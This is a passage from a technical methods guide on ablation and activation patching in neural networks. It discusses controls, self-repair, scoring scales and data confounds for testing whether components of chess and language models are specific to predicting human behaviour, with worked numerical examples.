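Zhang and Wang add a second term to the estimate to account for changes in the gradient. For a single activation that changes by $\delta$, with gradient $g$ and second derivative $h$, the corrected estimate is $g\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$. In the example above, if $h$ were $-0.16$ at the starting activation of 0.5, the second term would be $-0.18$ and the estimate would fall from 0.30 to 0.12. A high ratio of the second term to the first, here 0.6 in magnitude, suggests that the original estimate may be unreliable. In one model, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, though it flagged 40 percent of all components. *RelP* (2025) proposes another substitute, relevance patching, and finds that it matches direct patching more closely. The simplest precaution is to use the approximation only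 to choose a generous shortlist, then patch each component on it directly.

### Active components that don't matter

An attention head or neuron can respond strongly to human games and still have no effect on the prediction. Later layers may not use its output, or another component may cancel it. Cancellation appears to be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. Information about the player could therefore show up clearly in one layer and largely disappear in the next.

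*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives a small example from a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Two attention heads in its first layer had similarly selective attention, but ablating one had the largest effect of any head in the network, and ablating the other had almost none.

The reverse error, missing a component that the network needs, is just as important. A component that tracks the position of every piece may have the same activation in human and engine games, which gives it a $t$ near zero, but the network can't predict anything without it. Localizers don't detect shared components like this one. This may partly explain why *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) found that ablating the units a localizer ranked lowest sometimes did more damage than ablating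 the ones it ranked highest.

### Zero, mean and replacement ablation

Having chosen the components, the experimenter has to decide what to put in place of their activations. The options test different things.

| Type of ablation | New activation | What a rise in loss implies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The network relies on something the component contributes, possibly just a constant amount |
| Mean | Its average over many inputs | The network relies on how the activation varies between inputs |
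| Random replacement | Its value on another input chosen at random | As for the mean, but the new value is one that the component really produces |
| Matched replacement | Its value on the paired input | The network relies on the particular difference between the two inputs |

Suppose a component has an activation of 5.5 whenever a person is playing and 4.5 whenever an engine is. Setting it to zero might seem like the neutral choice, but zero is far below both values. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, suggest measuring such changes on a common scale. For a new activation $v$, the dose on a human game would be

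$$k = \frac{z_H - v}{z_H - z_A}.$$

A dose of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and a dose of 1 replaces it with the engine value. Zero ablation corresponds to a dose of $k = 5.5$, so it shifts the activation by more than five times the difference between a person and an engine. If the network then predicts human moves badly, the reason may be that later layers received a value that never occurred in training.

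Mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5 if the average comes from equal numbers of human and engine games. If 90 percent of the games are human, the average is 5.4. The dose is then only 0.1 on human games, while on engine games the component's value moves 0.9 of the way to its human value. This would damage engine predictions much more, and the result could look like a single dissociation. The average should therefore give both kinds of game equal weight.

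Matched replacement keeps the activation realistic, but as well as removing information, it adds information that favours the wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared the methods in Qwen2.5-32B. When they ablated neurons chosen on one formal reasoning task, accuracy on the other tasks fell by 32.9 percentage points with matched replacement, 8.0 with mean ablation and 6.2 with zero ablation. An experimenter should therefore use the same method on both kinds of player, because a large drop under replacement can't be compared with a small drop under zero ablation. A result that appears under all the methods is more convincing.

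Graded doses are the best protection against unrealistic activations. The experimenter tries $k = 0.25$, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 instead of making one large change, and plots both losses. If the human loss rises steadily across this range, the component matters under conditions that occur in normal operation. If nothing happens until the dose goes far beyond 1, the damage is probably weak evidence about normal operation. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, the responses of other components were close to a straight line between 0 and 1 but levelled off beyond that.

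### Random components as a control

Removing anything from a network tends to make it worse, so an ablation test should compare removing the chosen components with removing random ones. The random components should match the chosen ones in number, because removing more components usually does more damage. They should also match in layer, because damage to an early layer can spread through later layers, and in activation size, because zeroing a large activation changes the network more than zeroing a small one.

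The experimenter also needs enough random sets. Jamaa and colleagues used 15 for each model and combined the results across models. In a single network, 15 sets would be too few for a simple comparison, because the chosen components would do more damage than all 15 by chance one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time. With 999 sets, this would happen one time in 1,000.

As a control, Tsvilodub and colleagues instead ablated an equal number of units whose activations differed least between the two conditions. These may include units that every prediction depends on, so ablating them isn't a neutral baseline, and randomly chosen components are a safer control.

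Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) used a more demanding control. They searched 5,000 random sets of three attention heads and kept the 16 that best matched their chosen set in depth, in damage to the task and in how much they changed the output. In the chess network, an experimenter could look for random sets whose removal raises the loss on humans by 0.30 nats, as much as removing the chosen components does. If removing those sets also raises the loss on engines by about 0.25 nats, but removing the chosen components raises it by only 0.02, then the chosen components are more specific to humans than random sets that do the same damage to the loss on humans.

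### Swapping only the identity of the agent

The patching test with human and engine labels also works on language models. The experimenter copies an activation from a run in which "a person" makes the choice into a run in which "a program" does. Everything else in the prompt stays the same, so any change in the prediction must come from information about who is choosing.

To measure the change, the experimenter can use the logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible answer before it converts them into probabilities. Let $D$ be the logit of the typical human choice minus the logit of the typical program's choice. *Test, then Route* (2026) scores patches with a formula that fits this case:

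$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{program}}}{D_{\text{person}} - D_{\text{program}}}.$$

If $D$ is $-1$ with the program label, $+1$ with the person label and $+0.5$ after the patch, then $R = 0.75$, meaning the patch has moved the prediction three quarters of the way from the program's choice to the person's. The study also ignores apparent switches between the two answers when their combined probability is below 0.30, because a patch that badly disrupts the prediction can change which answer ranks higher by chance.

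*Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how models that process speech use tone of voice, includes another useful check. Patching the first layer at the answer position had almost no effect, so the effect of patching a later layer wasn't something any activation swap would produce. Reversing the patch should also reverse the effect, so copying the program's activation into the person run should make the prediction more program-like.

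Identity swaps and ablation can produce different results for the same component. If a component calculates the best choice for any agent and has the same activation under both labels, swapping that activation changes nothing, while ablating the component harms predictions under both labels. Identity swaps therefore can't find shared generic circuitry. They can also miss human-specific circuitry if the model recognises people from their past behaviour rather than from the label.

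A successful swap doesn't show that a component is specific to humans either, since the component might only encode the label or how rational any agent is. The experimenter would still have to ablate the component and test the network on several artificial agents, including irrational ones.

### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant because the rest of the network compensates for the loss. The standard example is GPT-2 small completing the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for producing the right name. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57. Gong and colleagues report that ablating all three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the backups as well lowers the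 margin by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) approximates the change in the margin when a component is removed as the amount of self-repair minus the component's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.40 and other heads restore 0.30, the margin falls by 0.10.

Compensation could also create a false dissociation. Suppose a component of a chess model lowers the loss by 0.30 nats when predicting either people or engines. If later layers can restore 0.27 nats for engines but only 0.02 for people, ablation will raise the loss by 0.03 nats for engines and 0.28 for people. The component will look human-specific even though the intact network uses it equally for both.

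Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each of the other components twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the original set. Components whose effect grows after the removal are likely backups. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a true backup head above an unrelated head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact network. In the chess example, the experimenter would run this search on the engine games and then ablate the component together with its backups. If the engine loss rises sharply, the component was not human-specific. The experimenter can also prevent later components from compensating by holding them at their activations from the intact run.

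Researchers disagree about what compensation is. Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that become active after damage, whereas Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent repair is mostly opposition that existed before the damage. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect while other parts opposed them. As they weakened the main neurons, the opposition weakened in proportion. They found the same pattern in seven of the ten testable heads in the GPT-2 example. Patrawala and colleagues also found a nearly proportional response between adjacent layers.

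Graded doses can also help distinguish opposition that was already present from a dormant backup. Existing opposition should fade steadily from the smallest dose, while a dormant backup should do nothing until the damage reaches some threshold. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of change in Pythia-410M after removing ten heads one at a time. The backup response grew, and the heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so. Which account is right matters less for the human-specific question, because either process can hide a component's contribution.

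### Redundant components

Two components can mask each other's contribution even if neither changes when the other is removed. If both carry the information that a person is playing, and either one is enough, ablating one at a time has no effect, so the experimenter would wrongly dismiss both. Ablating them together reveals their contribution.

Patching in both directions can also expose this redundancy. Copying an engine activation into one of the two components during a human game has no effect, because the other component still carries the right information. But copying a human activation into one of them during an engine game changes the prediction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared how the two directions ranked attention heads. When the paired inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were almost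 identical, with a correlation of 0.996. For pairs of sentences with names, which differed more, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. This is a strong reason to use pairs that differ as little as possible, for example only in the label.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small lowered the margin on the name task less than ablating only the 26 heads known to be involved. Some of the other heads must therefore have been lowering the margin. The proof that a single resource cannot produce a crossover assumes that more of the resource never makes performance worse, so an experimenter who relies on it should check that each loss keeps rising as the ablation gets larger.

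Another way to look for redundancy is to delete everything found so far and repeat the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a check on circuits for telling living from non-living things. The second search found almost nothing in any of four models, but the paper notes that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many connections or appeared only with different data.

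### Components with several functions

A component may help predict people and also do something unrelated. When Tsvilodub and colleagues ablated units that their theory-of-mind localizers picked out, performance on entity tracking (following how things change over a text) fell by a similar amount. The units may have supported theory of mind by tracking who and what was where. In the chess network, a component that looked human-specific might actually track time pressure, which matters a lot for people and hardly at all for engines.

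Testing more tasks can help show whether a component is specific to predicting people. If ablating it harms both human prediction and a task with no agent in it, such as estimating the time left on the clock, the component isn't specific. Ablating a direction in activation space instead of a whole neuron can separate functions that share neurons, but Ahmad and colleagues point to a dispute over whether patching directions can act through dormant pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

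The number of components removed also affects the result. Han and colleagues removed between the top 0.05 percent and the top 5 percent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. With the smallest sets, ablation lowered accuracy about 13 times as much on tasks from the same domain as on tasks from other domains. With the largest sets, the ratio was only 2.6, because they included more neurons that many tasks share. An experimenter could therefore miss human-specific circuitry by testing only large sets, or miss how much predicting humans depends on generic components by testing only small ones.

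## Task difficulty and data differences as false causes

An ablation test can give the wrong answer if the two prediction tasks differ in something besides the kind of agent, even when the experimenter chooses components carefully, removes them cleanly and compares them with random ones. People are harder to predict than a deterministic program, which always makes the same choice in the same situation. Records of human behaviour also tend to be much more numerous, cover different situations and use a different format.

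### The same damage at two levels of confidence

Suppose a component is generic by construction because it adds 1 to the logit of the most likely move, whoever is playing. The intact network gives an engine's move a probability of 98 percent and a person's move 55 percent. Ablating the component only lowers both logits by 1.

The new probabilities follow from the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When a move's logit falls by 1 and the other logits don't change, its log odds also fall by 1. They fall from 3.89 to 2.89 for the engine and from 0.20 to $-0.80$ for the person.

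| | Engine's move | Person's move |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before ablation | 98% | 55% |
| Probability after ablation | 95% | 31% |
| Fall in percentage points | 3 | 24 |
| Rise in loss (nats) | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Fall in log odds | 1 | 1 |

The loss makes the component look about 17 times as important for predicting the person, although the component did exactly the same thing in both cases.

Accuracy, the share of moves for which the network's top guess is right, is also misleading because it changes only when the top guess does. The engine's move is still the top guess at 95 percent, so accuracy on the engine doesn't change. If the person had only two plausible moves, the other one is now the top guess at 69 percent. Accuracy-based scores are nevertheless common. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests small recurrent networks that judge either the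 motion or the colour of a stimulus, and computes a double dissociation index from the accuracy lost on the target task and on the other task. Such an index is reliable only if both tasks start about equally far from the point where the network's answer changes.

Psychologists encountered the same problem decades ago. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) argues that response probabilities are interesting only insofar as they reflect some underlying process, so researchers have to specify how the probabilities relate to that process. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) suspect that experimental psychologists have forgotten that a change of scale can remove any interaction that doesn't cross over. The interaction in the table above is one of these, since it disappears when the results are expressed in log odds.

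Statistical tests don't protect against false interactions. Domingue (2022) found that conventional regression models tend to produce them when the models' assumptions don't fit the scale of the outcome. Collecting more games would only make the false result look more certain.

### Scoring in log odds

The obvious remedy is to report the change in the log odds of the move, or the change in the logit difference between that move and a chosen alternative. Both are measured in nats, like the loss, but they don't flatten out as the move's probability approaches 1.

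This scale also suits transformers because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, each component adds its output to a running total from which the network computes the logits. A component can therefore easily shift a logit difference by a fixed amount, but a shift of 2 might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The choice of scale matters in real experiments. In GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured how strongly the effects of patching concentrated on the last token of a sentence's subject, and found a ratio of 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference.

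Some dissociations remain when probabilities are converted to log odds. In the example that introduced prediction loss, an ablation lowered the probability of a person's move from 0.40 to 0.20 and that of an engine's move from 0.60 to 0.58. The log odds fell by 0.98 for the person's move and 0.08 for the engine's, so the component still looks much more important for predicting the person's move.

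Logit differences can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage that only flattens the predictions may lower the probability of a wrong answer, which improves the logit difference even though the network performs worse. They advise checking the individual logits and computing several scores, because agreement between scores is stronger evidence than any single score.

A more sophisticated summary index is unlikely to help. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of putting two kinds of damage on a common scale. In GPT-2, the largest damage to one ability was over a hundred times the median, so the largest lesions dominated every index. Each index correlated with total lesion size at between $-0.88$ and $-0.97$, and the largest lesions counted as "selective" on all three. Converting the damage to ranks solved this, but then no single component could stand out from several hundred others.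 It seems better to compare components whose ablation causes similar total damage, and to show both scores.

### Components that only set confidence

Some neurons control how confident a network is without much affecting what it predicts. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons write into directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. But they also increase the overall magnitude of the final activations, which the network rescales to a standard size before computing the logits. The rescaling shrinks the other components of the activations, so the logits move closer together and the prediction becomes less certain.

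Stolfo and colleagues describe one such neuron in GPT-2 small as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents a very high loss when the model is confidently wrong. On repeated text, holding the neuron at its ordinary level reduced the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by up to 70 percent.

In a chess network, ablating a hedging neuron like this could produce a false dissociation. Suppose that removing it doubles all log odds. The probability given to an engine's move rises from 98 percent to 99.96 percent, and the loss falls by 0.02 nats. In another position, a person plays the favoured move 80 percent of the time, and the intact network correctly gives it 80 percent. After the ablation, the network gives it 94 percent. The average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.62 nats, because the network now gives too little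 probability to the moves the person plays the other 20 percent of the time. The ablation has harmed human predictions and slightly improved engine predictions, even though the neuron contains no information about people.

The symptom is that entropy changes a lot while the top guesses stay the same. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found this pattern after ablating the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium. A simple control is to divide all the logits after the ablation by the single number that gives the lowest loss on separate games. In the example, dividing by 2 undoes all the damage. If a component carried real knowledge of human blunders, dividing by a single number could not restore that knowledge.

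### Noise in human choices

Part of the difficulty of predicting people has nothing to do with the network. If people in some position play one move 55 percent of the time and another 45 percent, no predictor that knows only the position can get an average loss below

$$-(0.55\ln 0.55 + 0.45\ln 0.45) \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}.$$

The corresponding limit for a deterministic engine is 0. Human play is far from deterministic. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the moves of online chess players at many skill levels, and its top guess was right 53 percent of the time. A better network would be right more often, so this figure does not show how much of the remaining error is noise.

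Noise can bias the comparison in either direction, depending on what the ablation does. The table compares two kinds of damage in the two-move position, averaging the loss over both moves that people play.

| Damage to the prediction | Rise in loss on engine (nats) | Rise in loss on people (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 1 off the favoured move's logit | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Replaces the prediction with 50–50 | 0.67 | 0.005 |

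The 0.12 is smaller than the earlier 0.57 because the ablation improves the prediction whenever a person plays the other move. Pushing the prediction towards the wrong move still worsens it more for people than for the engine. Erasing the prediction worsens it far more for the engine, because the network had little information about the people's moves to begin with. Matched replacement tends to push the prediction towards the wrong move, while mean ablation tends to erase it, so the same generic component could look human-specific under matched replacement and engine-specific under mean ablation.

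In the extreme case, a task is so difficult that the network can't do it. Ablation can't reveal a circuit for a skill the network doesn't have, so the GPT-2 comparison in the study by Han and colleagues is useful only as a baseline.

### Matching the two tasks

Research on patients suggests one way to make the tasks comparable. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, warned that a group can show a larger deficit on one task merely because that task discriminates better between strong and weak performers. Chapman and Chapman thought such artefacts confounded most studies of differential deficits. They recommended matching the tasks on reliability and on the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of item difficulty, as measured in healthy people only. In an ablation test, the intact network takes the place of the healthy people.

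The experimenter should pair each human move with an engine move to which the intact network gave nearly the same probability, because matching only the average probabilities can still produce a false difference. Suppose the network gives 55 percent to every engine move in the test, 98 percent to half of the human moves, and 12 percent to the other half. Both averages are 55 percent. An ablation that lowers the log-odds of each of these moves by 1 reduces the engine average by 24 points but the human average by only about 5, since probabilities near 0 or 100 percent change less.

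Han and colleagues used a coarser filter. They included a task for a given model only if the model answered both versions of at least 60 percent of the problems correctly, where chance was 25 percent. Average accuracy was between 81 and 85 percent in all four domains. This prevents large differences in baseline performance, but not differences in how confidently the model answers each item correctly.

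Matching human and engine moves by how well a network predicts them can make both samples unrepresentative. The human moves that the network predicts at 98 percent are mostly forced ones that anyone would play, such as recapturing a queen. The engine moves it predicts at 55 percent come from unusually obscure positions. The matched set may therefore leave out most of the blunders and habits that distinguish people.

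Adding noise to the engine avoids this. Instead of always playing its best move, the engine can choose move $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta v_j}},$$

where $v_i$ is the engine's evaluation of the move in pawns and $\beta$ sets how consistently it picks the best one. If the best move is one pawn better than the only alternative, $\beta = 3.9$ gives it a probability of 98 percent and $\beta = 0.2$ gives it 55 percent. The experimenter lowers $\beta$ until the engine is as unpredictable as a person, ideally in each type of position separately, because people are more consistent in simple positions than in complicated ones.

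The network has to train on the noisy engine's games. If the experimenter adds noise only during testing, the network will still assign the best move a probability of 98 percent and will be wrong more often. A noise-matched engine also makes different mistakes from people. Its errors depend only on how much worse a move is, whereas people make some bad moves because they look attractive. Matching the noise therefore rules out unpredictability as an explanation of a dissociation but leaves the pattern of human errors as a possible cause.

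### Damage at several doses

Even with matched tasks, comparing results at a single ablation strength can mislead. Han and colleagues found that ablating the smallest sets of neurons lowered accuracy within the same domain by 15.0 percentage points, while ablating the largest sets lowered it in other domains by 16.6 points. Anyone who compared only those two figures would miss the specialisation that appeared whenever the sets were equal in size.

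The experimenter can guard against this by ablating each set of components at several strengths and plotting the rise in human loss against the rise in engine loss. Ablating random components gives a reference curve for general damage. If the candidate components fall on that curve, ablating them has only done general damage. If ablating them raises human loss far more than random ablation does for the same rise in engine loss, difficulty alone is a poor explanation.

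The experimenter can also vary difficulty as a factor in the design. *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) shows that a single process can mimic even a perfect double dissociation in brain activity if two regions respond most strongly at different levels of demand. The proof that one resource cannot produce a crossover assumes that such cases do not occur. The paper suggests adding a third factor with two levels. In the chess network, the experimenter would ablate two sets of components on easy and hard positions from both people and engines. A component that matters for hard engine positions but hardly at all for easy human ones is responding to difficulty.

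### Two kinds of difficulty

Two tasks can be equally hard for different reasons, so matching them for difficulty doesn't rule out a crossover caused by two generic resources, like the pattern memory and look-ahead routine described earlier. Such a crossover could also appear if predicting an engine requires deep search and predicting a person requires a long memory of that person's earlier choices, such as a favourite opening or a habit of attacking after losing a piece.

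Adding agents that break the usual pairing can expose this. Suppose the experimenter adds a scripted player that repeats whichever opening last won, and people solving puzzles with a forced checkmate. The rises in loss might be:

| Agent and situation | Remove memory (nats) | Remove search (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Person in an ordinary game | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Person solving a checkmate puzzle | 0.02 | 0.25 |
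| Engine in an ordinary game | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Scripted player that repeats openings | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The damage depends on what each prediction requires, and predictions about people are among both the more damaged and the less damaged. An experimenter who looked only at the first and third rows would have reported a human-specific memory component.

Another option is to hide the history from the network. Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 only the current position, whereas earlier networks of this kind received the last six. They describe the effect of history on human moves as "anecdotally small", and Maia-2 still predicted people better than its predecessors did. This suggests memory of the last few moves is not a large confound in chess, although six positions are too few to reveal a player's habits across games. In a repeated bargaining game, people react to how others treated them earlier,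 so hiding the history would make much of their behavior unpredictable to the network.

Localizers have this problem too. A contrast between hard and easy problems may pick out components that serve any demanding task, which might be why the arithmetic localizer that Jamaa and colleagues used found units that mattered for theory of mind.

### Differences between the records

Human and engine records also differ in ways unrelated to difficulty. Human games contain positions that result from blunders, and such positions rarely arise in games between strong engines. In text, a story about a person has names, feelings and everyday verbs, while a description of a program is more likely to have states and numbered actions. A component that responds to emotional words would then be important for the items about people and useless for the items about programs.

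The choice of paired inputs determines which difference patching can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version locates the components that track the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. A human anecdote paired with a program's log would differ in agent, wording and format, so researchers could not tell which of these differences a successful patch had transferred.

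An experimenter can estimate how much of a result the prompts' wording might explain. Han and colleagues grouped their 46 tasks by which neurons they shared, then grouped them again by prompt similarity alone. They scored each grouping by its agreement with the four cognitive domains, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The neurons scored 0.78. The best measure of similarity in meaning scored 0.39, word counts 0.12, and the input embeddings of one of the tested models (its first numerical encoding of each token) 0.04. Wording explained part of the grouping, but much less than the neurons did. The same check on human and program prompts would be a useful minimum. If word counts alone can separate the two sets, the experimenter should rewrite the prompts.

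### Human data in the majority

Most of the behaviour in a typical training set is human, which can also create a dissociation. Suppose that in some position people play move A 60 percent of the time and move B 40 percent, while an engine always plays B. One component carries the label identifying who is playing. With the label, the network's predictions match both sets of move frequencies exactly. When the experimenter removes the label, the network predicts the mixture of moves in its training data.

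If 90 percent of the training data is human, the mixture gives A a probability of 54 percent and B 46 percent. The loss on the engine rises by 0.78 nats, but the average loss on people rises by only 0.007. The component looks specific to engines because the network's default prediction is already close to the correct one for people. If the training data is half human and half engine, the same ablation raises the loss by 0.36 nats on the engine and 0.19 on people, and the apparent specificity mostly disappears.

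Stolfo and colleagues identified individual "token frequency neurons", which move a model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in its training text. In a chess network trained mostly on human games, the equivalent neurons would adjust how strongly each prediction favours moves that are common among people. These neurons might look human-specific, but in a network trained mostly on engine games they would make the same adjustment for moves that are common among engines.

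Balanced training removes this confound. Tang and colleagues faced a related imbalance because games between players of very different strength are rare, so they sampled those games more often during training. Repeating rare games risks making the network memorize them. Engine games are easy to generate, so an experimenter can add new ones instead. Balancing addresses only the "source of the data" sense of human-specific, and only the part that comes from frequency.

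The training data of a finished language model is hard to rebalance, so the next best control is to test the model on human and program situations that are about equally rare in text.

### The same situation for both agents

The experimenter can remove the remaining difference in source by giving both agents identical situations. This is easy to do in chess by taking positions from human games, using an engine to generate a move for each one, and training the network to predict both the human's move and the engine's. Because the board, opening and format are then the same, any remaining dissociation must come from the label or the behaviour, though these two are still confounded.

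Tang and colleagues compared several predictors on the same positions from human games. The engine Stockfish, at the highest of three settings, chose the human move 37 percent of the time for the least skilled of three groups of players and 45 percent for the most skilled. Leela, another engine, averaged about 44 percent across the groups. The engine and the person therefore choose the same move in a large share of positions, and there the same prediction is correct for both. The informative positions are those where they disagree, but people probably depart from the engine more often in harder positions, so the experimenter has to match difficulty again after selecting them.

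Positions from human games also over-represent situations that people tend to get into. It would be fairer to add positions from engine games and ask people to choose a move in those too.

### Crossing labels with behaviour

Labels and behaviour come apart once the experimenter shows some human games with an engine label and some engine games with a human label. A component that relies on the label and one that relies on the behaviour then produce different patterns. In this invented example, the network also has each player's earlier moves, from which it could work out who is playing:

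| Label shown | Who actually moved | Remove a component that uses the "human" label (nats) | Remove a component that predicts human habits (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Person | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Engine | Engine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engine | Person | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Human | Engine | −0.15 | 0.00 |

The first two rows show the ordinary comparison, which can't distinguish the components. In the last row, removing the label component improves the prediction because the network no longer uses the false label. Damage that depends on the player supports the behavioural sense of human-specific, while damage that depends on the label supports only the "label" sense, which Kim's guessing games tested.

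Mislabelled games are unlike anything in ordinary training data, so the network might handle them strangely. A cleaner test is to train a new network with random labels or no labels. Learning a label component would not help this network, which has to recognise people by how they play.

### A program that plays like a person

A component could pass all of these tests and still be tracking errors that a program can also make. Testing for this requires a third agent, a program that copies human errors. A network like Maia-2 can fill this role if it samples moves from its predicted probabilities, because it would then hang pieces about as often as people do, and in similar positions.

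The copy is most useful alongside the noise-matched engine, which makes as many mistakes as a person but not the same ones. If ablating a component harms predictions of people and of the copy but not of the noisy engine, the component captures a human style of error. This supports calling the component human-specific in a loose behavioural sense, although strictly it is generic because it also helps predict an artificial agent. If the ablation harms only predictions of people, the component depends on something that the copy lacks.

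The difference between real people and the copy may be trivial. A copy that receives only the current position can't have habits that depend on earlier moves, so a memory component would seem to distinguish people from the copy. The copy may also smooth over differences between individuals. Before relying on the copy, the experimenter could train a separate classifier to tell its games from real ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the copy is too poor to support a claim that some component is specific to real people.

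| Confound | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Different baseline confidence | The dissociation appears in loss or accuracy but disappears in log odds | Score in log odds and match items on the intact network's predictions |
| Components that set confidence | Entropy changes but the top guesses don't | Rescale the logits after ablation |
| Noise in human choices | The result reverses between mean ablation and matched replacement | Train and test on a noise-matched program |
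| Different amounts of damage | The chosen components fall on the same curve as random ones | Plot both losses at several doses |
| Search against memory | The damage follows what the prediction requires, for people and programs alike | Add programs that need memory and human tasks that need search |
| Different situations, wording or format | Word counts or openings alone can separate the two sets | Use the same situations and wording for both agents |
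| The label | The damage follows the label when it is false | Cross labels with behaviour, or train without labels |
| Mostly human training data | Predictions of programs drift towards human choices after ablation | Balance the training data, or match how rare the situations are |
| Errors that a program could share | The damage extends to a program that copies people | Add a human-like program and compare it with the noise-matched one |

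## Tests on networks where the right answer is known

Each of these controls protects against one kind of error. To measure how often a whole ablation procedure gets the right answer, researchers have to try it on a system whose workings they already know. None of the systems tested so far predicts both people and artificial agents, so the results apply only indirectly to human-specific circuitry.

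### Removing rewards from the record of a known player

Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested a common line of reasoning about human choices. A researcher trains a network to predict people's choices in a game with rewards, then removes the rewards from its input. If the predictions hardly get worse, the researcher concludes that the people hardly relied on rewards. Xie checked this conclusion using simulated players with known decision rules.

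The first game was a restless bandit, in which a player chooses among four options whose payoffs drift over 200 rounds. The simulated player keeps an estimate $Q$ of each option's value. After receiving a reward $r$, it moves the estimate for the chosen option part of the way towards $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q).$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.25, a reward of 70 would raise an estimate of 50 to 55. The player then scores each option $a$:

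$$u_a = w\,\frac{Q_a - \bar Q}{c} + (1-w)\,sK_a .$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average estimate, $c$ is a fixed scale, and $K_a$ is 1 for the option chosen last and 0 for the others. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for players who tend to repeat their last choice and $-1$ for those who tend to avoid it. The reward weight $w$ sets how much rewards matter compared with this habit. The player takes the top-scoring option 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random from all four.

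The second game had 25 options on a grid, where neighbouring squares gave similar rewards. Its players combined what they had learned about rewards with a tendency to choose squares near their last choice.

Xie used seven reward weights from 0 to 1 and trained separate predictors at each. They were GRUs (recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward), transformers, and a fine-tuned LLaMA language model with 70 billion parameters. Xie then replaced the past rewards in each player's record with those of another player at the same weight, leaving the choices unchanged. The true decision rule received the same altered records, so its response showed how much the replacement should matter. The results at a reward weight of 1 were:

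| Predictor | Original loss, restless game (nats) | Rise in loss, restless game (nats) | Rise in loss, grid game (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True decision rule | 0.356 | 2.067 | 1.504 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.458 | 0.429 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 | 0.015 |
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.194 | 0.715 |

At this weight, only rewards guide the players' choices. Yet in the restless game, the transformer's loss rose only 4 percent as much as the true rule's. Anyone who used the transformer to judge how much the players rely on rewards would have wrongly concluded that they hardly rely on them.

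### How past choices stand in for missing rewards

When a player follows rewards, its choices reveal something about those rewards. If it has picked the third option six times in a row, that option has probably been giving high rewards. Guessing evenly among the four options gives a loss of 1.386 nats, but in Xie's training data at a weight of 1, knowing only the previous choice left about 0.665 nats of uncertainty about the next choice. Also knowing whether the previous reward was high or low reduced this only to 0.602.

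Xie also trained networks that never saw rewards. LLaMA's loss was 0.475 without rewards and 0.392 with them. At every weight, all three kinds of network beat four simple rules, such as predicting that the player will repeat its last choice, so they had learned more from the sequence of choices than these rules capture.

A network that sees rewards can use both rewards and choices, so when the replaced rewards contradict the choices, it can still rely on the choices. The true rule can't do this at a weight of 1, so it follows the false rewards and often gives a high probability to the wrong option. Its loss is 0.08 nats when the player picks the option it rates most likely and 3.69 nats otherwise. The average loss of 2.423 nats after the replacement therefore implies that the player picked that option only about 35 percent of the time, down from about 92 percent.

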